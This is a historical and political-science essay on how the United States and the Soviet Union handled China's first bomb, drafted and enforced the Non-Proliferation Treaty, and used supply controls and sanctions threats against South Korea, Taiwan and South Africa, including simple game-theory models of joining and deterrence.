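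American officials had better reason than they knew to doubt that a strike would work. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and believed that a reactor at Baotou was producing it. But the first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson thought China might never be able to finish. The plant had made its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, so a sabotage team sent only to Baotou would have left Lanzhou running. By the time of the September lunch, Chinese workers had assembled the test device once to check the design.

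Lyndon Johnson greatly feared war. He was trying to keep China out of the fighting in Vietnam and faced an election in November. He approved a spy flight over Lop Nur in September, but the CIA cancelled it in October, mainly because an incident so close to the election would be embarrassing. Given this caution, the government was unlikely to send bombers.

There is less evidence that Washington spared China in 1964 to use it against Moscow. A few State Department experts argued that a small Chinese nuclear force might restrain the Soviet Union without threatening the United States, but Burr and Richelson could not establish that senior officials were persuaded. The motive was stronger by 1969. In August of that year, Nixon told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China was against American interests, and he was already looking for an opening to Beijing. But one history that Burr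 and Richelson cite argues that he seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose review appears in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), argues that both superpowers put wider strategy ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons when the two conflicted. Their approaches to each other over China fit that view. Each superpower at some point wanted the Chinese programme stopped, but never at the same time and on terms the other would accept. In 1964 this lack of agreement was the main obstacle, because the US president had already ruled out an unprovoked attack without Soviet help.

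### France and China outside the test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev had wanted France in the treaty from the start, but he agreed that France need not be an original signatory once Harriman accepted that it should join later. Khrushchev told Harriman that he could not agree to isolate Beijing while France was also refusing to join. In January 1964 France told Washington that it would recognise the communist government in Beijing.

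France and China suffered little for staying out of the test ban treaty. After the Chinese test, an American committee on nuclear proliferation considered and rejected a radical policy that included blockading France's Pacific test sites and possibly using force against China. But the treaty barred its parties from helping any other country conduct the tests it prohibited, and in 1966 the United States held up exports of advanced computers to French weapons laboratories partly for that reason.

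The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear tests underground after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, even though France and China, which had not joined, still tested in the open air. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout from its tests. France ignored the court's interim order, but announced the next year that it would move its testing underground. Hunt records in *The Nuclear Club* that China followed in 1980.

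## How two rivals agreed to police the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. But less than four years after China's first test, they had jointly written the NPT to stop other countries from following, and they then pressed their own allies to join it. Moscow worried most about West Germany.

### Drafting around West Germany

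West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its own territory. The promise did not rule out sharing control of American ones, and Moscow saw the NATO missile fleet that Dobrynin had complained about in 1963 as a way to do so. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the West German government still did not accept Poland's postwar border.

The American draft treaty, presented in August 1965, barred nuclear states from putting weapons under another country's national control but did not rule out the NATO fleet. The Soviet draft, presented in September, barred any transfer of weapons or of control over them, including through an alliance.

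The talks progressed once President Johnson lost interest in the jointly owned fleet. In late 1966 American and Soviet negotiators settled on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The United States gave up the fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to existing arrangements, under which American forces kept custody of American weapons in West Germany. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical texts with the article on inspections left blank. Western European countries wanted Euratom, their own atomic energy organisation, to check their plants, but the Soviet Union did not trust them to inspect themselves. A compromise supplied the missing article in January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

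Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald, cites a document in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations explained that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could start a third world war. India's criticism of the treaty annoyed Moscow largely because it might encourage West Germany to resist as well.

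Other governments were also watching West Germany. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on what West Germany did. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008), a study of why countries joined the NPT, describes the exchange. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

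### What the treaty offers and demands

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article I, these states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help any other country make them. All other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire them, and in Article III to accept international safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

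In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to trade in it. Article V offers the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for canals and mines, at a price that excludes research costs. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Verdier concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept this promise. How much this hurt the treaty is unclear. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds only thin evidence linking disarmament steps to specific successes in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

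The treaty's main instrument against outsiders is Article III, which lets parties sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear country only under safeguards, whether or not the buyer has joined. Like the shipyard rules in the Washington Naval Treaty, it places the duty on the sellers. But an outsider had to accept inspections only on what it bought, so it could import a reactor under safeguards and run an uninspected plant beside it.

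The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. It entered into force on 5 March 1970 with a little over forty members, about a third of the countries then in the UN. France and China did not join until 1992. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the others that declined at first. The parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Today about 190 states belong, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

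### A theory of collusion

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use game theory to argue that scholars' two usual explanations of the NPT are each incomplete, and that the treaty could work only as a grand bargain and a cartel at once. In the grand bargain explanation, countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament. In the cartel explanation, the superpowers imposed the treaty on everyone else.

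Until well into the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each saw advantages in letting selected allies have the bomb. But if one armed its allies, the other could do the same. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with weapons, and American officials later feared that a South Korean bomb would lead Moscow or Beijing to arm North Korea. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a discussion of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Coe explains that once both sides have armed their allies, neither has gained much on the other, and both have lost influence over allies that need them less.

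Each superpower had already lost influence over an ally that built nuclear weapons. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, six years after its first nuclear test, and China was by then openly hostile to Moscow. Coe and Vaynman argue that these experiences made both superpowers more willing to make sacrifices for a ban that covered everyone.

Enforcing a ban means quarrelling with friends, withholding aid and perhaps using force. If dozens of countries had been determined to get the bomb, coercing them all would not have been worth it. But most governments preferred that neither they nor their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and they would comply willingly as long as they expected someone to stop the few that wanted the bomb regardless. Coercing those few made it safe for the others to comply, which in turn kept the number of countries to coerce small.

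The superpowers also had to work together to coerce other states, and not only to share the burden. If the United States forces an ally to abandon a weapons programme, it loses some of the ally's goodwill. If the Soviet Union does not show the same restraint, it can arm its own clients or offer the resentful ally the help that Washington has refused. So each superpower will restrain its friends only if the other does too, and if neither rescues a state that the other is pressing. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other countries.

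They find such behaviour in the negotiation of the treaty, in pressure on other states to accept it, and in responses to suspicious activity, as when Moscow alerted Washington in 1977 to what looked like a South African test site. They also compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, which supports the theory's predictions. Coe reports that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to every state, including some that never sought them but seemed interested or capable. This is good evidence that American policy had stopped favouring friends, but weaker evidence of how hard Washington tried, since objecting is much easier than imposing sanctions.

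Soviet policy towards India fits the theory badly. When India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. Nuti, following research by Balazs Szalontai, gives two reasons: West Germany had by then accepted the treaty, and a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China. Moscow had enforced the rule against the spread of nuclear weapons for as long as doing so helped to keep them from West Germany.

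### Parity, Germany and falling dominoes

Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change in policy, and puts more weight on the Soviet Union's growing ability to hit the United States with nuclear weapons. While American territory was safe, Washington could strengthen NATO by placing missiles in Europe and giving allies some say over them. By 1960 a congressional committee inspecting American bases in Europe had found that American control over some of these weapons was dangerously weak. Washington could tolerate that only until a war in Europe could lead to the destruction of American cities. The crises over Berlin and Cuba then persuaded Washington and Moscow to bring nuclear weapons under tighter control and to settle their differences in Europe, above all over Germany. On this view, better relations between the superpowers helped produce the NPT, and the treaty did little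 to cause them.

Miller, by contrast, argues that China's test in 1964 convinced American officials that one new nuclear state would lead to several more, and that letting a few friends have the bomb was therefore no longer safe. Coe replies that if these domino effects had been so strong, the United States could not have stopped most other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons after China, India and Israel did. He thinks the Chinese and Indian tests may have mattered instead because they exposed gaps in existing controls. China showed that even a country with modest industry could build a bomb, and India showed that one could be made with technology sold for peaceful use.

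The timing suggests that China's test did not start the change. In 1961 the Kennedy administration was already discouraging allies from building bombs, trying to talk France out of keeping its own, and fitting American weapons in Europe with locks that only the United States could open. As Coe points out, this was after France's first test but before China's. But the United States was also becoming vulnerable to Soviet missiles in these years, so the dates do not help decide between Coe and Nuti.

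Fear of a West German bomb explains well why the superpowers argued mostly about sharing weapons within NATO while drafting the treaty. It explains less well why Washington kept pressing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan to forgo nuclear weapons after West Germany had joined. A mutual interest in restraining allies explains that better. Each superpower could also have had its own main reason, since states can agree to enforce a limit without fearing the same country.

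### Who joins, and at what price

Verdier asks how the superpowers could bring other countries in most cheaply. His model consists of pairs of neighbouring rivals, such as Argentina and Brazil. If only one state arms, it spends *c* and gains influence worth *z*, while its neighbour loses *z*. If both arm, their influence cancels out and each has spent *c*. As long as *z* is larger than *c*, each state is better off arming whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

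The superpowers offer a reward for joining, *a*, such as nuclear technology, and threaten a penalty for staying out, *d*, such as a ban on nuclear trade. If its neighbour has disarmed, a state gets *a* by joining and *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out and arming. It therefore joins when

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

If the neighbour has armed, joining yields *a* − *z* and staying out yields −*c* − *d*, which gives the same condition.

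Suppose that arming costs 2 and that the treaty's reward and penalty are worth 1 each, for a total incentive of 2. A state with *z* = 4 would gain 2 from arming, which the incentive just matches, so it joins. A state with *z* = 6 would gain 4, so it needs 2 more, which the superpowers can provide in a separate deal, for instance by promising to defend it. A state with *z* = 12 would gain 10, so it needs 8 more. If keeping one more country non-nuclear is worth 5 to the superpowers, they will give the second state a total reward of 3 but will not give the third a total of 9. They do better to leave the third state out of the treaty and impose the penalty, which also helps keep the threat of a penalty believable to other states.

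A treaty that offered every member a reward of 9 would bring in all three states, but most of what it gave out would be wasted. All members of a treaty get the same terms, so the high reward would also go to countries that would have joined without one, such as Verdier's example of Saint Lucia, which has no nuclear ambitions. Separate deals avoid this waste but take time and effort to negotiate. The most efficient arrangement combines a modest treaty for states with little at stake, extra deals for those with somewhat more, and exclusion for the few with the most. Verdier thinks this is why the superpowers did not write a guarantee to defend every member into the NPT.

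Members may also cheat, so Verdier adds a probability that inspectors miss the cheating. Those who are caught face a penalty and lose their reward. Suppose inspectors miss half of all cheating. The state with *z* = 6, brought in by an extra reward of 2, will comply if it expects a penalty of at least 5. If the superpowers instead bring it in by raising the penalty for staying out from 1 to 3, the penalty for cheating must be at least 7, because the state has no extra reward to lose if caught. Superpowers that force outsiders into a treaty, rather than rewarding them for joining, therefore need better inspections or harsher punishment for cheating.

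### The test on membership

Verdier tested the model on how quickly countries ratified the NPT between its signing and 2002. His largest sample covers 157 countries, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers, and 151 of them ratified. Countries in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar countries without one. A superpower's formal promise of defence raised the rate by 71 per cent. American aid made little difference. Larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, were slower to join. The number of states already in the treaty had no noticeable effect in that sample, which counts against the idea that governments joined because others had.

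The result for defence guarantees depends on treating Latin America separately. Members of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, joined the NPT more slowly than other states, and Verdier has no ready explanation. Countries in the region had signed their own treaty banning nuclear weapons in 1967, which may have made joining the NPT seem less urgent.

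Verdier also looked at the years from 1977 to 1991, when the countries that exported nuclear equipment disagreed over what to sell and their joint group stopped meeting. Ratifications ran at about half their rate in the years before and after. More countries joined once France and Germany returned to a common policy after the Gulf War of 1991. This supports his prediction that fewer states join when enforcement weakens. But over the same period the Cold War ended, the break-up of the Soviet Union created new states that had to decide whether to join, and elected governments had replaced military ones in Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Verdier writes that these later members, apart perhaps from some former Soviet republics, received no special inducements. Yet South Africa is among them, and he says elsewhere that American diplomacy was important there.

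Ratification is also an imperfect measure of restraint. Verdier counts Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea in his data as countries that joined, though by his account all four began cheating between 1977 and 1991.

### Protection and low demand

If a superpower's protection made countries so much more likely to join, perhaps alliances, and not the threat of punishment, kept most of them from building bombs. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy organisation, says that countries restrict themselves voluntarily under the arrangement because it makes them feel safer, and attributes much of that safety to American power. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, classify potential nuclear states by the threats they face, their strength relative to their enemies and whether an ally protects them.

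The contrast between Norway and Sweden supports this view. Norway, a NATO member, ruled out nuclear weapons early, while Sweden, which had no such alliance, kept a weapons programme until 1972. What reassured the allies is less clear. The historian Hal Brands, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, wonders how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American promise itself and how much from the troops stationed there.

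Many countries needed no protection to forgo nuclear weapons. Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco quickly ratified the treaty, and Verdier thinks some of them would have accepted much less than it offered. Enforcement explains little of their restraint. But low demand for nuclear weapons may itself reflect pressure that outsiders do not see. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that threats work mainly by discouraging programmes before they begin.

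Verdier counts the superpowers' security guarantees as part of what they offered in return for compliance, so he does not treat protection as a rival explanation. India would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed, but a superpower that gave up its nuclear weapons could no longer promise to defend allies with them. Some of those allies might then have wanted their own, so meeting India's demand could have lost the treaty other members. Verdier adds that the loss of Soviet protection around 1991 led North Korea, Iraq and Iran to speed up their programmes. This argument fits North Korea, which had a defence treaty with Moscow, much better than Iran, which had no such protection to lose.

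### When the enforcers disagree

Verdier assumes that repeated dealings between the nuclear powers make them act "like a single player", but he does not model how. His model therefore shows what a united group of enforcers should offer and threaten, but not whether the group will stay united. A state with a high *z* could look for an enforcer willing to break with the others, which would lower the penalty for staying out. Even in the treaty's early decades, France and China were nuclear powers outside it, with no obligation under it to refuse help.

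Coe and Vaynman explain why the enforcers were united, but only for a world with two superpowers that each lead a bloc. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist who reviewed their article in the same forum as Brands, asks whether the United States could keep bearing the burden of enforcement alone, and whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with it as the Soviet Union did.

Two rivals may also make worse enforcers than one dominant power. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that competition between the superpowers gave countries outside the NPT chances to escape pressure, and that the end of the Cold War greatly strengthened American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The surge in ratifications after 1991 is consistent with this. Collusion between rivals may work better than open competition and still leave more room for evasion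 than a single dominant state would.

A government also has to be consistent over time for others to believe its threats and promises. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American policy partly to agreement at home, which made Washington's deals credible over the long term. The mutual restraint that Coe and Vaynman describe would be hard to sustain if each new administration reconsidered it.

The nuclear powers have since become less united. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, says Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, judged the near-term prospects for American cooperation with either country on nuclear risks "very dim", but saw no reason to assume they would stay that way.

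## Supply controls, sanctions threats and pressure on dependent states

India carried out its first nuclear test in May 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Because India had not joined the NPT, nuclear suppliers had to ask whether their own terms of sale were too loose.

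### Closing the outsider's advantage

Seven nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. NPT members already had a committee that listed the goods needing safeguards, but France had not joined the treaty and was willing to sell reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The new forum, which included France, became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had fifteen members when it published its guidelines in January 1978.

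Under the guidelines, a buyer had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, even a peaceful one, and to accept IAEA safeguards on them. If the buyer copied an imported reprocessing or enrichment plant, the copy needed safeguards too. Suppliers were also to show restraint in selling such plants. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

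The 1978 guidelines left the NPT's gap open, because a country outside the treaty could still run its own uninspected plant beside an imported reactor. Suppliers could close the gap by selling only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Canada adopted this rule in 1976 and the US Congress wrote it into law in 1978, but France and West Germany refused to follow. In 1979 Argentina, then outside the NPT, turned down a Canadian reactor and chose a West German one without the full-scope condition.

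The group adopted the rule only in April 1992, after the main European exporters had accepted it. From then on, a country outside the NPT could import reactors only if it opened all its nuclear plants to inspection. This removed much of the reason for countries such as Argentina and Brazil to stay out, and both joined the NPT later in the decade. The rule mattered less to countries that had already built weapons, and in 2008 the group exempted India from it.

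Historians disagree about how well the controls worked before 1992. Jayita Sarkar, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, argues that Washington struggled to control nuclear trade in the 1970s and 1980s because much of the equipment also had civilian uses and other governments wanted the sales. Nicholas Miller replies that before 1980 America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt, and that he knows of no clear state-sponsored case since. His list covers only sales that governments approved, so it leaves out smuggling and private firms, which were Pakistan's main route after 1980.

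### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States had much more influence over countries that relied on it for defence. South Korea signed the NPT in July 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975, so it was not yet a party when its weapons programme began. In 1971 the Nixon administration withdrew about 20,000 of the American troops stationed there. President Park Chung-hee's government then started secret work on a bomb, arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and discussed buying a Canadian research reactor of the type India had used.

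After India's 1974 nuclear test, American officials worked out that South Korea was seeking nuclear weapons. President Park Chung-hee ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty under American and Canadian pressure but kept a contract for a French reprocessing plant. Washington then threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor, and the American ambassador warned that the whole relationship, including military support, was at risk. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

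South Korea did not entirely give up the option of building a bomb. A new institute continued related research, and interest in one revived in 1977 when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw American ground troops. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979. Park was assassinated by his intelligence chief that October, and the next government closed most of what remained of the program. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA.

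Taiwan was a full party, having ratified in January 1970. It lost its place in the IAEA after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, but inspections continued under an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan had bought a Canadian research reactor like India's, tried to buy reprocessing equipment in Europe, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised not to reprocess fuel.

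Washington doubted him, and in 1977 it demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor and dismantle the laboratory. It threatened to end nuclear cooperation, including the supply of fuel for Taiwan's new power stations. Taiwan complied, later restarted the reactor, and in the 1980s secretly began building another reprocessing facility. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan close the reactor permanently.

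In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) uses Taiwan to show that a credible threat can halt a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, suggests that Taiwan's leaders may have persisted for other reasons. They may have believed the threats but expected the United States to abandon Taiwan whatever they did, or they may have thought they could keep the work secret. Their fear of abandonment was reasonable, since the United States ended official relations with Taiwan in 1979.

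Threats stopped particular plants in both countries within a year or two, but the governments tried again when they felt less protected. Continued American access, through troops, inspectors and an informant, did as much as any single threat to prevent them from finishing. Washington has rarely had such access to a country that stayed outside the treaty.

### South Africa and the Kalahari site

South Africa had not signed the NPT. It had been building a pilot enrichment plant, the Y-plant, since 1971 and had never let inspectors in. South Africa had hinted at a bomb as early as 1965, but the United States did not begin to limit nuclear cooperation with it until the end of 1976. By then, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington 1999), the government had approved a nuclear explosive and an underground test site, and workers had finished one of two test shafts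 in the Kalahari Desert.

A Soviet satellite found South Africa's nuclear test site on 30 July 1977. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans seem to have had similar pictures but had not told Britain.

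Washington took the warning seriously. On 10 August 1977, Christopher sent the White House a draft reply saying that the United States would view a South African bomb with grave concern (Christopher 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). On 15 August, according to that month's newspaper report *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, Carter privately told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet reports. Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, so Western governments had to apply the pressure.

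The State Department's main source of leverage was nuclear supply. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, recommended asking South Africa for immediate access to the suspected test site and warning that a refusal would leave "no choice but to discontinue all nuclear cooperation". He wanted France to join the request because it was the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power programme, and he suggested an emergency meeting of the suppliers' group. He thought South Africa was highly unlikely to let inspectors see a real test site, but he was prepared to let it dismantle the site without admitting the site's purpose if it also accepted full safeguards and joined the NPT.

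By 22 August the demands were narrower. The U.S. Department of State's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, lists three assurances Washington wanted: that South Africa did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no test would take place. Washington was in effect offering some protection from wider sanctions in return, since the cable adds that without full public assurances the United States would be less able to "forestall or moderate" demands for action against South Africa at an anti-apartheid conference opening that day in Lagos.

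Carter announced on 23 August that South Africa had given the three assurances. He also called on the country to put its nuclear programme under international safeguards, as the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home. South Africa covered the shafts with concrete and abandoned the site but did not accept the safeguards. In October its prime minister, John Vorster, denied having promised Carter anything. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo in November, though mainly because of apartheid.

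The two superpowers shared an aim but remained rivals. While Moscow was asking for American help, its news agency accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa build the bomb. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* repeats an allegation that the Soviets considered attacking the Y-plant and that American officials rejected the idea.

### What the pressure stopped

The cancelled August test would not have produced a nuclear explosion. The Y-plant had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium, so engineers had loaded the device with depleted uranium for a "cold" test of its mechanism. They planned a real test for 1978. The American cable was therefore right that no nuclear test was imminent. The pressure prevented the cold test and, more importantly, left South Africa without the site for the real one.

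Outside pressure did not stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons. It withdrew its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium from the Y-plant in January 1978. Armscor, the state arms company, completed the first deliverable device in 1982 and added roughly one every eighteen months. By the end of the 1980s South Africa had six bombs and parts for a seventh. American intelligence analysts had concluded in a 1977 assessment that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*).

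Denying supplies could do little against South Africa, which mined its own uranium and had already built an enrichment plant. The cutoff was also incomplete, as French companies kept building the country's two power reactors. Washington limited its pressure because it also wanted South Africa's help in ending the war in Rhodesia.

Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald, credits American pressure with keeping South Africa's nuclear arsenal hidden until the country gave it up. This probably overstates the effect, because secrecy was also South Africa's own plan. In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy of neither confirming nor denying that it had the bomb. If the country came under threat, the government would reveal the weapons privately to Western governments to persuade them to intervene, and it would consider a public test only if that failed. In 1988 Armscor built a hangar over one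 of the old test shafts to keep a public test possible.

In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash near southern Africa of the kind a small nuclear explosion makes. A panel of scientists appointed by Carter concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but the CIA disagreed, and the question remains disputed. South Africa did not have enough enriched uranium for a complete device until November, which is evidence that it had not tested one of its own.

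South Africa disarmed twelve years after the Kalahari crisis, under a different leader. In September 1989 F.W. de Klerk told his advisers that ending the country's isolation required dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat that had justified the bombs was fading. The government closed the Y-plant in February 1990, took the weapons apart one at a time, and joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. It did not reveal that it had had nuclear weapons until March 1993.

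Sanctions may have contributed to that decision, but the sanctions that isolated South Africa were mostly about apartheid and went far beyond nuclear trade. Joint superpower pressure quickly ended preparations at one visible site, but the weapons programme continued in secret for another decade.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller argues that cases like South Africa give a misleading picture of sanctions. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American nuclear sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds a turning point in the late 1970s, when the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that required the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside the rules, although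 the president could waive the penalty.

After that, sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way, but the threat of them discouraged countries that depended on the United States for trade or security from starting new ones. Miller adds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian nuclear power makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, which fits the threats over South Korea's reactor financing and Taiwan's fuel.

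A simple calculation shows the logic. Suppose a government values a bomb at *b*, expects sanctions with probability *p*, and would lose *s* if they came. It starts a programme only if

*b* > *p* × *s*

Suppose a country values the bomb at 5 and would lose 20 under sanctions. If it puts the chance of sanctions at one in ten, its expected loss is 2, so it pursues the bomb. If new laws raise the chance to one in two, its expected loss is 10, so it does not. A country that values the bomb equally but would lose only 4, because it trades little with the United States, pursues it even if sanctions are certain.

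When the threat of sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States, a selection effect follows: the sanctions themselves fall mainly on countries that have already decided to bear them. Suppose twenty governments want a bomb, and the threat deters fifteen that depend on the United States. The other five start programmes, and sanctions persuade one of them to stop. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show one success in five, although the policy prevented or ended sixteen of the twenty programmes.

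The actual success rate is about as low. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's later book in Saunders and colleagues, notes that imposed sanctions ended an existing programme in only three of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982. Sanctions can still work when a government has misjudged *p* or *s*. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and did not expect to be punished. Iraq and, for a time, Iran faced broader international sanctions than they had expected.

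### Other explanations for the same pattern

Deterred programmes leave little trace, so Miller has to infer deterrence from the countries that did not start one. Other things changed in the same decade, and Fuhrmann suspects that the NPT caused some of the effect Miller finds after 1976. Miller answers that dependence on the United States still matters in his statistics after he controls for NPT ratification. He also points out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws were not.

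Macdonald points out that the suppliers' group formed at almost the same time as the sanctions laws. Miller replies persuasively that export controls should have hindered all buyers, yet several countries have begun weapons programmes since the late 1970s, none of them firmly aligned with the United States. Macdonald herself notes that by some accounts the group had little effect before the 1990s.

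The effect of American protection is harder to separate from the effect of American threats. A country that hosts American troops has more to lose from sanctions, but it has less need for a bomb. Protection alone cannot easily explain why the pattern changed in the late 1970s, since most of the alliances were much older. But South Korea and Taiwan had sought weapons when American protection seemed to be weakening. The renewed American commitment to South Korea after 1979 may have done as much as the new laws to keep South Korea from trying again.

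Sarkar doubts that the threat was as consistent as Miller's argument requires. Carter used a waiver to send nuclear fuel to India after the 1978 law, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but says it was much stronger than before 1964. He concedes that he has little direct evidence of what leaders in the threatened countries were thinking. The case for deterrence therefore rests on a strong statistical pattern and a few well-documented episodes, and it is much weaker for countries that did not need the United States. Miller and Narang's *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) draws the same lesson about the limits of unilateral US export controls and sanctions.

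### Is American leverage declining?

Miller's sample ends in 2000, near the height of American power. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that the conditions behind his result are disappearing. To coerce a country, the United States must also be strong relative to other great powers, because otherwise the country can turn to one of them. By one common index, China's share of world power rose from 11 per cent in 1989 to 23 per cent in 2016, while the American share fell from 15 to 13 per cent. The index includes measures such as population and steel production, so it probably overstates China's power.

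A state can more easily resist pressure from one trading partner when it can turn to another. Of 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, American companies supplied four, while Russian and Chinese companies together supplied nineteen. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment in a binding agreement but had to settle for a statement of intent, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors on easier terms. Argentina had also used competition between suppliers to get easier terms in 1979. By 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than it had in 2017, before the United States reimposed sanctions.

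Even a painful threat fails if the target expects punishment whatever it does, as Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but sanctions remained and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although evidence showed that Iran was complying.

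Political scientists call this the assurance dilemma. If a government expects sanctions with probability *q* even when it complies, complying reduces its expected loss by only (*p* − *q*) × *s*. In the earlier example, sanctions would make the country lose 20 and *p* was one half, so complying saved it an expected 10 if compliance was safe. If it thinks the chance of sanctions after complying is 0.4, complying saves it only 2, and building the bomb looks worthwhile again. Tougher sanctions do not help much unless Washington can also convince the government that complying will bring relief.

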